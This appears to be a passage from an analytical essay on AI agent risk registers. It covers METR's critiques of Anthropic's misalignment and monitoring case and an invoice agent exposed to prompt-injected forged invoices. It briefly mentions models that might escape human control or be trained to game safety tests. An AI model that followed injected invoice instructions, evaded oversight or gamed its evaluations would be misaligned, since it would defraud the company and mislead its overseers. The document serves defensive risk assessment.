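In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them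 to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for a rating matters as much as the rating. A risk that is low because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe could become high with the next model, while one that is low because a safeguard works may stay low after an upgrade. A register that recorded only "low" would not distinguish between the two.

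The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. METR had far more access for a separate project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so readers have to take much of that assessment on trust.

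Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. On this view, an outside reviewer of a developer's report has little firm evidence to check.

### What a company that only uses agents can copy

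The company with the invoice agent has an easier argument to make than Anthropic because it can test most of its claims, which are about payments, limits and clerks. The argument could fit on one page.

| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot send more than $500,000 a day | The payment system refused test payments above the cap | The agent finds a second credential |
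| A fraud cannot run for more than a day without a check | Staff skipped a check on purpose, and the system suspended the agent | Someone turns off the suspension during a busy period |
| A clerk will stop most payments to false accounts | Clerks stopped 18 of 20 planted forgeries | Fraudsters learn how the checks work |

The third claim is the weakest. Eighteen out of 20 is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, and real fraudsters may be better at forgery than the company's own staff. The first claim is the strongest because it holds for any model, however capable, as long as the agent has no other way to pay. A company should prefer claims like this and be wary of any that assume the agent isn't capable enough to find a workaround.

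Internal audit or a manager from another department could do the review instead of an organisation like METR, provided that they had no part in setting up the agent. Their task is to write the best case they can that the row is wrong. The company should also agree beforehand that the risk owner cannot edit the review, which would give the reviewer more freedom than Jurkovic and colleagues had.

An enterprise should not copy a developer's risk rating into its own register. Anthropic's "low" rating refers to catastrophic harm, and the supporting argument is mostly about how Anthropic uses the models internally, so the rating doesn't indicate how often a model will pay a forged invoice.

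### The invoice agent's row, rewritten

With these records in place, the company can return to row 14, on forged invoices.

| Column | Original entry | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A fraudster emails forged invoices containing a prompt injection, and the agent pays them | The same, for agent A-07 and the model version in its inventory entry |
| Likelihood | 25% in a year | 25% now; 5% to 15% once telephone checks begin (a judgement, with no record of attempts) |
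| Impact | $200,000 | Likely $200,000; at most $1 million (two daily caps) |
| Exposure | $50,000 a year | $50,000 a year now; $10,000 to $30,000 with telephone checks |
| Response | Telephone the supplier before the first payment to an account | The same, using a number from the contract and never one from the invoice; suspend the agent after 24 hours without a check |
| Risk owner | Head of accounts payable | The same, with power to suspend the agent |
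| Indicators | None | First payments to new accounts; planted forgeries that clerks miss |
| Next review | March 2027 | March 2027, or after any event on the list |
| Links | None | Inventory entry, one-page argument, and the row for a corrupted supplier list |

The impact entry improves most. The new row keeps the original estimate, which depends on staff noticing the fraud within minutes, but adds a tested maximum. A board can compare that maximum with the company's risk appetite or use it as one point on a loss exceedance curve. The row also expires when the model or a permission changes, and its owner then has to revisit it.

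The likelihood estimate is barely better than before. Nobody knows how many fraudsters will try, and nobody can find out from logs of the agent's behaviour. The planted forgeries test only the tricks that staff thought of, so a new kind of prompt injection could work much better. The maximum would also be wrong if the agent found a forgotten key. The rewritten row at least labels the likelihood as a judgement, so readers will not mistake it for a measurement.

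### Would more records lead to better decisions?

All of this costs money. Suppose an inventory entry takes an hour a year per agent because software writes most of it, and the tests, indicators and written argument take 80 hours. At $100 an hour, full records for 200 agents would cost

200 × 81 × $100 = $1.62 million a year

In the earlier example of 200 agents, the expected loss was only $100,000 a year, an average of $500 per agent, so it would make no sense to spend $8,100 a year on records for each one. If the company kept an inventory entry for every agent and the other records only for the ten with the highest maximum losses, it would spend $100,000. That still equals the expected annual loss, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the company fears a very bad year. The invoice agent had an expected loss of $264,600 a year before the daily cap, so full records for that agent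 are easy to justify.

A sceptic could reply that the saving came from the cap rather than the paperwork, and that a manager can set a cap in an afternoon without an inventory or a written argument. This objection has some merit. Long documents also don't guarantee sound reasoning. Anthropic's August report has 186 pages, and METR still found its case on misalignment inadequate. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* of February 2026, METR had also concluded that the report it reviewed did not adequately support its conclusion. Staff who have to produce 200 written arguments will probably copy most of them from one another, and directors may then wrongly believe that somebody has examined each agent.

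But a year later, when people have forgotten why a cap exists, someone may double it to clear a backlog, and without an inventory the risk owner may never hear of it. Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal things a company has missed. Anthropic found the transcripts of its fourth incident while assembling material for METR. That is a single case, and no study seems to have measured whether such records improve decisions in general.

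The company is less likely to produce useless paperwork if it decides what each record is for before anyone fills it in. For example, if clerks miss more than four of 20 planted forgeries, the head of accounts payable suspends first payments to new accounts until the checks improve. Without an agreed response, a warning may change nothing, as happened before the Hugging Face breach. An indicator should be in the row only if someone can name a response to it.
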